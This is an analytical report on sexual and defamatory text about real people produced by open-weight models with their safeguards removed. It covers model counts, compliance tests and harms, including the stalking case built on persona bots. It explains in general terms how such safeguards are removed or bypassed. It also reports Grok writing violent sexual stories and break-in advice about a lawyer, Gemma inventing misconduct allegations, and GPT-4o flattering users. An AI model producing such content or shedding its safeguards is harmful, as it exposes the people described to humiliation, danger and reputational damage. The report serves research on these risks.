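# Sexual and Defamatory Text About Real People Generated by Unrestricted Open AI Models

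## What counts as an unrestricted open model, and what does it write about real people?

An unrestricted open model is a text-generating AI system that anyone can download and run on their own computer, and that has been altered, or trained from the start, to rarely refuse requests. A user can ask it for a sexual story about a named colleague, or for a news report of a crime that a neighbour never committed. Most documented incidents, however, involve chatbots that companies run on their own servers, or downloadable models with their safeguards intact. Whether conclusions from these incidents also apply to an unrestricted model on someone's laptop depends largely on who controls the model and who can see what it writes.

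### Weights and safeguards

A language model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares them to knobs and dials in a machine. Developers choose how much access to give. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through models that people reach by app or by code, to models whose weights anyone can download. Downloadable models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are called open-weight models. People often call them open source, which is mostly wrong, since the developers tend not to release the training code and data.

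Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from producing certain content. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, add separate filters that check the prompt or the answer, or set licence terms. These safeguards hold up badly once someone has the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls the filters trivial to disable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that licence terms do not reliably survive when someone re-uploads an altered copy. The trained refusals are part of the weights, so they come with the download, but further training or direct editing of the weights can remove them.

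Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, distinguishes altering a model from jailbreaking, where a user gets a restricted model to answer by wording the prompt cleverly. The company behind a hosted chatbot can patch a jailbreak, but an altered model needs no special wording, and the alteration stays in every copy. Sokhansanj gave unsafe prompts to 20 altered models, which complied with 80.0% of them on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models, so "unrestricted" is a matter of degree. The prompts covered subjects such as election disinformation and criminal instruction, so the figures are at best indirect evidence of how the models would respond to a request about a named person.

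One safeguard, keeping dangerous material out of the training data, survives tampering fairly well, but it probably does little to prevent sexual or defamatory text about real people. In the experiments that Casper and colleagues review, filtering out whole scientific domains gave durable protection, while filtering for simpler tendencies such as toxicity did not. A false story about a neighbour takes no specialist knowledge. Any model that can write a short romance and a local news item can presumably write either one about a real person. The model need not be large, since Sokhansanj found that altered models with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as readily as models five times that size.

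### Fiction, accusation and impersonation

A user could ask a model for three kinds of text about Marta Quell, a television weather presenter invented for this example. The first is sexual fiction about a named person, such as a story in which Quell and a cameraman, snowed in at a mountain hotel, spend the night together. The reader knows that it never happened. The second is a false factual accusation, such as a news item reporting that Quell took money from a ski resort to forecast snow, which does damage only if somebody believes it. The third is the output of a persona bot, a chatbot that the user gives Quell's name, her catchphrases and a few facts about her life so that it chats and flirts as Quell in the first person.

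Models can also make false accusations without being asked to. Fortune (2025) reported that in autumn 2025 Google's own version of Gemma, an open-weight model with its safeguards intact, invented allegations of sexual misconduct against US Senator Marsha Blackburn. Google replied that it had never meant the model for factual questions. The fault was hallucination, the tendency of models to state made-up things as fact, and training a model to refuse harmful requests does not cure it. Altered copies of Gemma may well make the same kind of mistake, and unrestricted models will also write false accusations on request.

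Popular role-play services have had persona bots of real people from the start. Character.AI, a hosted service that opened in September 2022, let users talk to versions of Elon Musk and Socrates, according to Weiss and Sternlicht (2024) in *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*. They also interviewed a man who spent three to six hours a day with a bot modelled on the influencer Caryn Marjorie, but they do not say which model ran it. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) reports that a Character.AI creator has to fill in only a name and a greeting to make a bot, which is public by default. This kind of persona is a short piece of text added to a general model, so a user can add the same text to an unrestricted one.

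The categories overlap. When asked about ski resorts, the Quell bot may produce a confession to the bribe, which is an accusation against her in her own voice. The hotel story can lose its fiction label the first time someone pastes it into a group chat, and readers may then take it as fact.

Three areas of law often come up with such text. Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, communicated to someone else, that damages the person's reputation. The right of publicity is a person's right to control certain uses, mainly commercial ones, of their name, likeness or identity. Intimate-image laws forbid making or sharing sexual images of a person without consent, and now often cover AI-generated images. Text does not fit easily into this last category, in statutes or elsewhere. For example, the glossary of Bengio and colleagues limits non-consensual intimate imagery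 to photos and videos.

### Where the model runs

The most private way to use a model is to run it on one's own machine. It works without an internet connection, and the developer can't see what users ask it. Outsiders see this only by accident. WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the security firm UpGuard scanned the web for badly configured machines and found about 400 exposed AI systems, some of which were leaking sexual role-play prompts almost as users typed them. A model on a self-run server has not necessarily been altered, so the leak is evidence about the setting more than about unrestricted models. It also suggests how little outsiders would know about private use if every owner configured the machine properly.

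In a companion or role-play service, an operator runs a model, often an open-weight one, and users chat with it through a website or app. The founders of eight such services told Weiss and Sternlicht that they used or had used Meta's models. One of them, Chub AI, began in March 2023 as a catalogue of user-written characters and added its own chat service, built on Llama 2, that July.

Operators can usually read the chats. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found that Noé Campo can open every conversation on Seewa AI, a small companion site he built, although the site promised its users privacy. In the same investigation, the service closest to this subject is Minh Luong's OpenCharacter, which let users connect models of their choice, including open ones without safeguards. Luong read many of the chat logs, found them disturbing,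 and said that most were romantic or sexual role-play. The article does not include how many of the chats concerned real people.

Big general-purpose services seem to avoid altered models. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. This count would not include companion sites that run a model on their own servers.

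A company that keeps its weights and runs its own chatbot can change the chatbot's restrictions, even if they are loose now. OpenAI can moderate what ChatGPT produces and ban users who keep breaking the rules, and early makers of erotic bots on top of ChatGPT spent their time evading that moderation. Incidents involving company-run chatbots are decent evidence of what a language model will write about someone and how the text affects that person. They are poor evidence about control of open models, because the company could have intervened and nobody can do that when a model runs on a stranger's laptop. Intervening also has side effects. When Character.AI imposed age restrictions in 2025, smaller services went on Reddit to recruit the users it had shut out, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported.

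### Who can see, stop or undo the text

Six different actors can be involved between a model's training and a story about Marta Quell appearing on a forum. Each has some power over the outcome, though most have less than one would expect.

| Actor | Can see | Can stop | Can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, who trains and releases the model | Nothing of private use | The release, beforehand | Little: may publish a better version, which users can ignore |
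| Modifier, who removes the safeguards and shares the result | Download totals at most | Sharing of the altered version | The upload, but no copies of it |
| Model host, the website that stores models for download | Files, descriptions, download totals | New downloads from its own site | The listing, but no copies |
| Service operator | Usually every chat | Particular requests, characters and users | Chats and bots on its own servers |
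| User | Everything they ask for and receive | The request, and any sharing | Their own copy, but nobody else's |
| Site where the text appears | The post, rarely its origin | Posts and accounts | The post, but no copies elsewhere |

Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024), in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, describe a similar chain, using sexual imagery as their example. In their chain, developers screen the training data, developers and modifiers add filters, hosts moderate models tailored to making such images, app developers build in detection and reporting, and social networks limit the spread. A modifier who aims to remove safeguards will not add filters. The host's role is also harder to apply to text than to images.

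With pictures, people often make a separate model file for each victim. Civitai, a host for image models, deleted at least 50,000 files that imitated real people, nearly all of them named after a female celebrity or internet personality. The technology news site 404 Media found users re-uploading such files to Hugging Face, the main host for language models, under names like "Test model". A moderator could look for the Civitai files, but sexual or defamatory text doesn't require a separate file for each person. The host stores only a general model that rarely refuses. Quell's name first appears in the prompt, on the user's machine, after the user has downloaded the model.

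At the end of the chain, the forum's operators can read the post but often cannot tell that a machine wrote it. Tse and colleagues note that anyone running a model locally can leave out or strip the markers that label text as AI-generated. They also treat it as an open question who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes. Quell is outside the chain and learns of the text if somebody shows it to her.

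### Why a release is permanent

A company that runs its own chatbot can change it for every user at once. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI can stop offering the file, but it cannot roll back existing copies, which will keep working.

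Microsoft deleted its WizardLM 2 model within hours of releasing it because the researchers had missed a required toxicity test, but several people had already downloaded it and copies spread, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Sometimes there is no central listing to delete. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gives the example of a model that Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a network in which users pass files directly to one another.

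Bengio and colleagues consider removing a model from a popular host a significant barrier for many casual users, and a person who wants a spiteful story about an ex is more likely to be a casual user than a weapons maker is. But Tse and colleagues point out that the difficult work needs doing only once. After one skilled team strips the safeguards and re-releases the model, ordinary users can download the result. Removal helps to the extent that these users don't look elsewhere, and nobody seems to have measured how often they do.

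After Senator Blackburn's complaint, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, but kept the model available through its programming interface, VentureBeat reported. Neither decision affected the copies on other people's computers. If Google then trained a version that no longer invented the allegations, only people who chose to switch would have it, and users of an altered Gemma would have to wait for someone to alter the new version too.

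A developer has full control of an open model only until its release, and some developers make use of that time. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework of Tse and colleagues, gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model in 2026 before it published the weights. But the framework's red lines, the outcomes that should suspend a release, concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI. None of them would delay a model's release because it writes false or sexual stories about one real person, such as a weather presenter.

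## How common are these models, and how often are they used this way?

Unrestricted models are easy to find, and Hugging Face has recorded tens of millions of downloads of them. Nobody knows how often people use them to write sexual stories or false accusations about real people. Researchers have counted the models and tested how readily they comply with requests, but they can't observe most of the use. The closest evidence comes from companion services, leaked chats and bots of celebrities.

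### Counting the models

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained terms such as "uncensored", "unrestricted" and "roleplay". After removing duplicates and models that do not generate text, Sokhansanj had 8,608 repositories (folders that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts, as of 9 September 2025. Hugging Face hosted over 2 million models at the time, so these were less than half a percent of the total.

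The site had recorded 43.1 million downloads of these repositories, though figures were missing for about a tenth of them. For comparison, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single model with its safeguards intact, had 38.4 million.

Both numbers are rough. The term "roleplay" probably matches some storytelling models whose safeguards nobody removed, and the search misses altered models with less obvious names. Download counts are also an unreliable measure of how many people use a model. One person may download the same file every week onto a new rented cloud machine, and a companion site can download a model once and use it to serve thousands of customers.

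Many of the models can run on a home computer. The most common size is about 8 billion parameters, which takes up roughly 16 gigabytes and fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card. Twenty accounts, most of them apparently belonging to individuals or small teams, published the models that made up 85.8% of the recorded downloads.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) reported a larger number. They collected 17,104 models from Hugging Face and trained a classifier on about 2,400 that they had already labelled. The classifier sorted the rest using their descriptions and the models and datasets they came from, which helps when a model's name is uninformative. It labelled 11,598 as uncensored. About three quarters of these are compressed copies of other models, which leaves about 3,000.

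The download figures from Lin and colleagues need even more careful reading, because ten models account for nearly half of all downloads and most of the ten are general-purpose. Mistral-7B-v0.1 has the most, about 20 million. Mistral AI released it without built-in moderation, so nobody had to alter it, and people download it for all sorts of work. The download total is therefore weak evidence of demand for models that won't refuse requests.

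The supply of these models is growing. Michigan Public reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models with one popular type of alteration, compared with about 600 in 2024. New tools have made the alteration much easier, and some of the added models may be copies.

Lin and colleagues searched the models' descriptions and tags for ten kinds of use. They found 3,446 models that developers advertised for "not safe for work" role-play, 2,411 for sexual content and 2,369 for "not safe for work" storytelling, with some models in several groups. None of the ten kinds concerns real people or false accusations, but this is weak evidence that nobody uses the models that way, since developers have little reason to advertise it.

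### Testing whether they comply

Sokhansanj used 50 prompts to test 20 altered models from the main model families, with only five unaltered models for comparison. The altered models complied with 80.0% of unsafe prompts and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Among the unaltered models, a small DeepSeek model complied with 39%, and the other four averaged about 14%. Partial answers counted as compliance. DeepSeek R1 drafted the prompts, and Sokhansanj edited them by hand. GPT-5 graded the answers, and in a sample of 300, its verdicts on whether the model had complied almost always matched Sokhansanj's.

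None of the 50 prompts is a request for sexual content. Those closest to defamation mostly concern institutions, such as requests for a fake Huawei memo about layoffs and a fake leaked document alleging corruption in China's Central Military Commission. One prompt names a real person and is a request for an invented endorsement of an unapproved drug by a scientist such as Zhong Nanshan. Such an endorsement could well damage a scientist's reputation, but this is a single prompt, and the 80.0% figure is an average over very different requests.

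Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful prompts, five in each of eleven categories including adult content, to 84 uncensored models and a smaller group of models with safeguards. The table shows the share of answers that contained no stock refusal phrase, overall and for four of the categories.

| Category | Uncensored models | Models with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 89.0% | 30.0% |
| Privacy violation | 76.2% | 32.1% |
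| Hate, insult and violence | 53.3% | 19.3% |
| Adult content | 39.8% | 15.0% |
| All eleven categories | 69.3% | 23.1% |

The uncensored models' result for adult content, 39.8%, is the lowest of the eleven categories, which is odd because sexual role-play is one of the things their developers advertise most. Part of the explanation may be that the sample included models that nobody had tuned for erotica. The scoring may also have lowered the result. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of 227 phrases such as "As an AI language model, I cannot", so a model that opened with one of these phrases and then wrote the story anyway would have counted as refusing. With only five prompts in the category, the result is probably a poor guide to how a model built for sexual role-play would respond.

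Neither test has a category for defamation, and the gap between altered and unaltered models may be smaller for false accusations than these results suggest. A model with its safeguards intact may write a local news item about a neighbour's arrest, because the request does not look harmful in itself and the model cannot check whether the arrest happened.

### Who uses them, and for what

Outsiders usually can't record what happens after the download, because the model then runs on the user's own machine. Someone who has written a sexual story about a colleague also has good reason not to admit it in a survey.

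Much of the remaining evidence is anecdotal, and Michigan Public describes it that way. Several accounts on X said they had used altered models to generate pornography. Michigan Public does not specify whether the pornography was text or images, or whether any of it involved real people. People who post about this use are also unlikely to be typical users.

Weiss and Sternlicht interviewed 18 developers and founders for their January 2024 investigation of companion services. The founder of Chub AI told them that the site's annualized revenue was more than $1 million. Chub had thousands of characters, usually drawn in an anime style, and the ones the reporters describe are invented. The bot modelled on Caryn Marjorie is the clearest case of a real person in their account of uncensored services. Although the revenue figure is the founder's own, the article is good evidence that a paying market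 existed early on. The reporters were mainly looking for sexual scenarios involving fictional minors, so the article gives little idea of how much of that market involved real people. Demand has probably continued, since the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in 2026 that users banned from stricter platforms were turning to uncensored ones.

Lin and colleagues looked for such services more systematically. They started with 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services, found 188 that seemed to generate text, and identified the underlying models for 65. Of these, 52 used at least one uncensored open model, and 37 of the 52 offered "not safe for work" role-play. One of them, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users according to its Discord page. These services are closer to a privately run unrestricted model than Character.AI is, but users still reach the model through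 an operator. Most of the 52 also offered ordinary or closed models, so even a log from a single service would mix output from several kinds of system.

The share of services that are sexual depends heavily on where researchers look. Lin and colleagues found the web applications by searching directories for words like "uncensored" and "NSFW", and by taking everything listed in two directories of adult chatbots. They also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for programs that used the uncensored models by name. Only 14 of the 229 programs they found were made for "not safe for work" role-play or storytelling. Most were general tools for running a model at home, with harmless stated purposes. Users could still ask these tools for anything, and their requests would not appear in the code.

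### Leaked and exposed chats

The exposed servers that WIRED reported on offer a rare look at how people use models they run themselves. UpGuard (2025) could read prompts on 117 of the roughly 400 machines it found. Fifty of these showed only a standard test question about physics, and 44 had no prompt. Three were running long erotic role-plays, each with a different open model. UpGuard checked two of the three once a minute for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages from 108 scenarios.

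UpGuard reported that five of the scenarios involved fictional children. It could have counted scenarios about real people in the same way, but published no such count. Even with that count, two badly configured servers would be a very small sample. The servers may also have been small services with many customers, since 108 scenarios is a lot for one person in a day. UpGuard only watched the traffic and sent no prompts, so it did not test whether the models would refuse anything.

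Hosted companion services leak far more. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* describes an unprotected server that held 43 million messages from over 400,000 users of Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. In April 2026 another service, MyLovely.AI, exposed about 113,000 explicit prompts, according to Help Net Security's *113,000 explicit prompts from AI girlfriend platform exposed*. Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach* notes that these prompts came with links to the resulting images, so they are evidence about image requests at least as much as about text.

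The figures from both leaks count users, messages and prompts, not the people users wrote about. Searching the files for celebrities' names would be easy, though it would raise the ethical problem of reading stolen private chats. Private individuals are harder to count. If a user writes a scene about "Emma from work", a researcher cannot tell from the text whether Emma exists. A user may also give a real colleague a false name, and then no search would find her.

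### Bots of real people

The largest available count of use involving real people comes from Character.AI, where the company runs the model and filters its output. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2025) collected about 3 million characters between July 2024 and January 2025. They analysed the 2.1 million opening greetings that were in English and longer than 50 characters. They used the names in each greeting to link characters to fandoms, which are communities of fans of a series, game or celebrity.

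Characters that belonged to a fandom had received 22.3 billion interactions, and about 2.2 billion of these were with bots of real people. Bots of K-pop singers accounted for 6.6% of all fandom interactions, bots of celebrities, many of them YouTubers, for about 2.4%, and bots of athletes for 1.1%.

It is unclear whether an "interaction" is a whole chat or a single message. Lee and Joseph treat the 2.2 billion figure as a count of separate chats, while *Caught in a Mafia Romance* treats what seems to be the same counter as the number of messages exchanged. If it counts messages, the number of conversations is much smaller than 2.2 billion, though it would still be large.

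Most of these conversations may have been innocent. Lee and Joseph did not measure how many were sexual, and they had the greetings but not the chats. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* comes closer to answering the question, using the descriptions of 1,468 of the most popular bots and 1,000 random ones. It found that 63% of the popular bots and 51% of the random ones set up an intimate relationship with the user, from a marriage to a secret crush. One popular bot, with about 25 million interactions, cast a K-pop singer as a chief executive and the user as his assistant, and strongly hinted at romance.

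Applying the 63% to the 2.2 billion would not show how much intimate role-play involves real people, because the 63% covers all popular bots, most of them presumably fictional, and the researchers did not count real people separately. They also noticed that the site's list of characters, from which they started, left out popular bots of real people such as Elon Musk. An intimate set-up also need not lead to a sexual chat, especially on a service whose users complain that the filters block even kissing.

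These numbers leave out almost all private individuals. To sort names into fandoms, Lee and Joseph kept only names that appeared in more than 25 greetings. A pop star's name easily passes this threshold, but a bot of someone's former girlfriend, or of a regional weather presenter like the invented Marta Quell, would not be counted as depicting a real person. Creators can also make a bot private, which keeps it out of such a collection, and people who want a bot of someone they know seem especially likely to do that.

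The Character.AI numbers are decent evidence that many people enjoy talking to imitations of celebrities, and some of them would presumably enjoy it on an unrestricted model too. But people who set up an unrestricted model at home are probably very different from people who chat with an imitation of a singer on a popular app. They may be more interested in sexual content, or they may be programmers tired of refusals.

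### From downloads to people

Researchers have measured reasonably well the supply of unrestricted models and how readily they comply with requests in general, but the existing figures aren't enough to estimate how many people have been targeted. If one in ten of Sokhansanj's 43.1 million downloads represents a regular user, and one in a hundred of those users has written something sexual or defamatory about a real person, then about 43,000 people have written such text. But both fractions are guesses. The total would be about 430 if each were ten times too high, and 4.3 million if each were ten times too low.

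Even a good estimate of how many users write this text would not show how many people they write about, because thousands of users may write about the same singer, while one student may write about everyone in his class. Complaints from victims would not show this either, because people can complain only about text they know exists.

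## What harm does the text do to the person it describes?

The worst documented harm came from text that reached other people. In Massachusetts, chatbots posing as a professor invited strangers to her house. On X, users spent a day getting the chatbot Grok to write violent sexual stories about a Minnesota lawyer. Companies ran the systems in both cases. There is almost no evidence of harm from text that stays on the user's machine, and philosophers disagree about whether such text wrongs the people it describes, even without such harm.

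### The professor's chatbots

James Florence Jr., an IT worker from Plymouth, Massachusetts, harassed a professor who had been his friend. He admitted the facts in the US Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), which says his campaign against her began in about January 2014. Late in the campaign, between about September 2023 and July 2024, Florence used her name, picture and personal information to set up at least three persona bots on two platforms. If another user asked where she lived, a bot could give her real address and add, "Why don't you come over?"

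Florence, who stalked a professor, used the chatbot platforms CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI, according to *A man stalked a professor for six years* (2025), a Guardian article stored in the AI Incident Database. He gave one bot details of her job, education, hobbies and usual clothes, her husband's workplace and the date of her mother's death. He instructed the bots to answer yes if a user asked whether she was sexually adventurous. Strangers then pulled into her driveway and parked outside her house. She and her husband installed cameras and hung sleigh bells on the inside door handles to alert them to movement, and she now carries pepper spray and knives.

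The effect of the bots is hard to separate from that of everything else Florence did. He had also posted her address and phone number next to doctored nude pictures on a website for shaming women, and he ran at least seven Reddit accounts in her name. She and her husband received about 60 texts, calls and emails between January 2023 and August 2024, starting months before the first bot appeared. The Guardian attributes the visits to the bots' invitation, which seems plausible, though the address was available elsewhere.

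In July 2025 a federal judge sentenced Florence to nine years in prison after he pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse images. His lawyer had asked for 57 months, the Plymouth Independent reported. The US Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025) describes a campaign in which he used 62 accounts to target more than a dozen women. Because the sentence covered all of this conduct, it is a poor guide to how stalking law would treat someone who had only set up the bots.

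This may be the closest any well-documented case comes to involving an unrestricted open model. 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform to Dox and Harass* reported that CrushOn.ai ran partly on a modified, "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama. The site may have used other models too, and neither the court record nor the press coverage identifies the model behind Florence's bots on either site. The choice of model may not have mattered much. A model with its safeguards intact can't tell whether a character is real, so it might also repeat an address from its instructions. CrushOn.ai had a rule against images of real people, including people the user knew, but it evidently didn't stop Florence.

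Someone with an unrestricted model at home could generate the same replies, but no stranger would see them. The platforms gave Florence an audience, and they also gave the police evidence. An investigator used subscriber records and a conversation with a chatbot administrator to learn how one bot worked. If a stalker ran a bot from his own server, the police would have no separate administrator to question.

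### Grok and Will Stancil

Will Stancil is a lawyer and political analyst who ran for the Minnesota House in 2024 and often argues on X. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users there. On 8 July 2025, users began asking Grok for violent sexual stories about Stancil, and it wrote them. Stancil said it had refused such requests two days earlier. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that other users got Grok to describe his murder, and that Stancil had counted hundreds of such posts by the end of the day. TheWrap's *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk After Grok AI Devises Plan* describes one reply that combined advice on breaking into his home with a sexual assault, then told readers not to commit crimes.

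When Stancil asked Grok what had changed, it replied that Musk's "recent tweaks" had loosened its filters, though a chatbot's account of its own settings is weak evidence. xAI gave a different explanation when it apologised for the antisemitic and other extremist posts Grok had written the same day. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that the company blamed outdated code that had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts". According to the fuller statement in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the code was active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model.

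If that explanation also covers the posts about Stancil, Grok had the same weights when it refused as when it complied, and much of its restraint must therefore have come from the instructions and code around the model. This part of the case applies well to open models, whose users choose their own instructions and filters.

An open model is less likely to draw the kind of crowd that used Grok to write about Stancil. He told the Star Tribune that he wasn't much bothered by what a robot wrote, but that the people asking for it unnerved him. They egged each other on in what he called a "feeding frenzy". Grok answered in public, so each user could try to go further than the last. Someone with an unrestricted model on a laptop could produce hundreds of similar stories, but they would have to post the stories themselves, and readers could not join in without a model of their own.

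Stancil had reason to take the posts seriously because, less than a month earlier, a gunman had killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband in their home. Stancil took screenshots of the worst posts before X eventually deleted them, and xAI temporarily took Grok out of service. Both newspaper accounts date from the same week, so they are evidence of alarm and threats but not of lasting effects.

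### Danger, shame, reputation and withdrawal

Text becomes physically dangerous when it includes a person's location and gives others a reason to go there. The most dangerous detail in Florence's bots of the professor was her real address, which he had to supply himself. An unrestricted model would not have the addresses of most private people either. Florence also did this kind of damage without AI, writing a false profile of another woman that listed invented sexual preferences and her home address and invited strangers to contact her for sex. The bots mainly saved him work, because they could answer every visitor at any hour.

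A text can humiliate the person it describes even if nobody believes it. Presumably no reader of the Grok posts thought the attacks on Stancil had happened. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) describes a growing body of research that locates the central harm of sexual deepfakes in making and circulating them without consent, rather than mainly in deceiving viewers. Breeze Liu, whose friend found her face on pornographic images, testified that her "whole world fell apart" (quoted in Stall, *From Consent to Control*). She spoke of having to look at how many people had viewed them. A written story can have a view count too, but whether it causes equally strong shame is unknown.

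Damage to reputation, by contrast, usually requires someone to believe the text or at least wonder about it. One of Florence's other victims, a friend of almost 20 years, became nervous about going to the grocery store in case people there had talked to accounts he wrote in her name and thought they had talked to her. Persona bots could cause the same fear, but an explicit story clearly labeled as fiction probably would not. The available reports on the two cases do not describe anyone losing a job, but blackmailers still tried to exploit the fear of disgrace. Strangers who had seen the professor's doctored pictures threatened to send them to her colleagues and students unless she made sexual images for them.

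Some targets withdraw from public life, though it is hard to say how many. The professor deleted her Twitter account after Florence tagged it in posts of her stolen underwear, before he made any chatbots. Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist, was hospitalized with anxiety and heart palpitations after a fake pornographic video of her spread, and she has said she censored herself afterwards. Stancil stayed on X because he thought it important to raise the alarm where politicians and journalists would see it. People without a political reason to stay may be quicker to leave.

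Researchers know more about stalking in general. The researcher TK Logan told Scientific American that victims may move house or leave a job to escape, and that some never feel safe again, even after the stalking stops. This supports taking the professor's case seriously as a long-term injury, but it is weak evidence of similar harm to someone who comes across a single story about herself.

The surveys are about images. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of sexualised AI images on X, reviews research in which participants strongly opposed both making and sharing such images without consent, especially images of sexual acts. Their answers varied with their gender, their relationship to the creator and their views on sexual consent. Opposition to a practice doesn't measure its effect on people. According to the Guardian article, the child safety organisation Thorn found that about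 one in ten American minors knew of cases in which friends or classmates had used AI to make intimate images of other children. That figure doesn't show how many children were victims, since a whole class may know of the same case.

Nobody seems to have done a comparable survey, or a clinical study, of people who found generated sexual text about themselves. Either would be hard to do, because researchers would have to find people who knew about the text and then separate its effects from those of the threats, images and phone calls that often come with it.

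How long the harm lasts depends partly on whether anyone will take the material down. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* also reviews a study of people who reported intimate images to platforms and often found the process opaque, hostile and ineffective. Twitter refused to remove one of Florence's impersonation accounts, which was still visible in February 2025, five months after his arrest. Many of his victims were still getting messages from strangers when he went to prison.

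### How text compares with images

A fake photograph is usually easier to believe than a story, because readers know that anyone can type a sentence and are used to sexual fiction. In *Pornography at the Edge*, Mag Uidhir and Pratt suggest that typical pornography aims for maximal realism because this best connects the viewer to the person shown. They treat slash fiction, erotic stories by fans, as a non-standard case. If they are right, a story about a colleague should give readers less of a feeling that they have seen her than a fake video would.

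But much of what people believe about each other reaches them as text. People don't expect a video with a dating profile, a leaked chat or a short news item about an arrest. Persona bots are most convincing in text conversations, because people usually get to know strangers online by exchanging messages. Some of the men who talked to the professor's bots may have thought a real woman had approved the invitation, even if they knew software was writing the replies. Hardly anyone would believe the explicit hotel story about Marta Quell, the invented weather presenter, but plenty of viewers might believe the news item about her taking a bribe from a ski resort.

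Text is also easy to vary. According to 404 Media's account of the allegations, Florence posted 128 images of the professor 687 times in just over a year, or about five times each on average. Users got hundreds of texts about Stancil from Grok in one day, and someone with an unrestricted model could leave it writing overnight. Image generators have presumably narrowed this gap between images and text. A thousand stories in a private folder may do no more damage than one. Volume matters most when the text is public, because a target or a moderator then has to deal with each new version.

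Text has an even clearer advantage over images in conveying personal details. A picture can show the professor's face, but it can't easily convey where her husband works or when her mother died. To pass on such facts with his images, Florence added writing or a photograph of her driver's licence. Text also doesn't require a photograph of the person. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that St. Clair, who sued in January 2026, alleged that Grok had altered real photos of her. Keeping photos offline would not protect someone from being the subject of a written story.

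An ordinary web search for a person's name can turn up text that contains it, whereas finding a picture without a caption takes a face search or luck. Florence seems to have understood this, because he put the professor's full name in the titles of the threads where he posted her images. An employer who looks up a job applicant might therefore find a false accusation more easily than a fake nude. The target can also search for her own name, which helps somewhat. But if the text uses only a first name and a workplace, she may never find it, even though everyone in the office recognises her from it. Conversations with a bot normally don't appear in search results, even when the bot's public description does.

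For a private person, the most harmful text is probably a believable accusation or impersonation that contains her full name and true details. A purely sexual story is likely to damage her reputation less than a realistic fake video would, but it may still humiliate and frighten her, especially if its author sends it to her.

### Text that nobody else reads

Suppose a viewer has an unrestricted model write the hotel story about Quell, reads it once and deletes it. Quell never learns of it and nobody else sees it, so none of the harms above has happened. Has he still wronged her?

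The philosopher Carl Öhman raised this problem for deepfake videos and called it the pervert's dilemma. *Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) retells his example. A puts pictures of herself online, and B uses them to make a pornographic video of her. The technology guarantees that A will never find out and that nobody but B will ever see the video or know about it. Öhman expects most people to say that B has done something wrong. Yet most people also accept ordinary sexual fantasies about others, and Öhman finds it hard to see why giving the fantasy a material form should matter (the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, 2020). Anyone who condemns the video but excuses the fantasy has to find some other difference between them.

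Öhman answers that the difference lies in society, not in the single case. Pornographic deepfakes belong to a system in which mostly male producers and consumers reduce women to sexual objects, and people's intuitions about B reflect that system. Rini and Cohen (2022) take a related view in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, which Kirkpatrick summarises as treating deepfake pornography as a kind of virtual domination of specific women. Kirkpatrick objects that such a video would also wrong a rich, powerful man, so oppression may explain why the practice is worse for women but not why it is wrong in itself. Öhman's answer is also hard to apply to text, because it depends on how gendered the practice is, and nobody has measured that for privately generated stories. Women write a good deal of the existing fan fiction about male celebrities, for instance.

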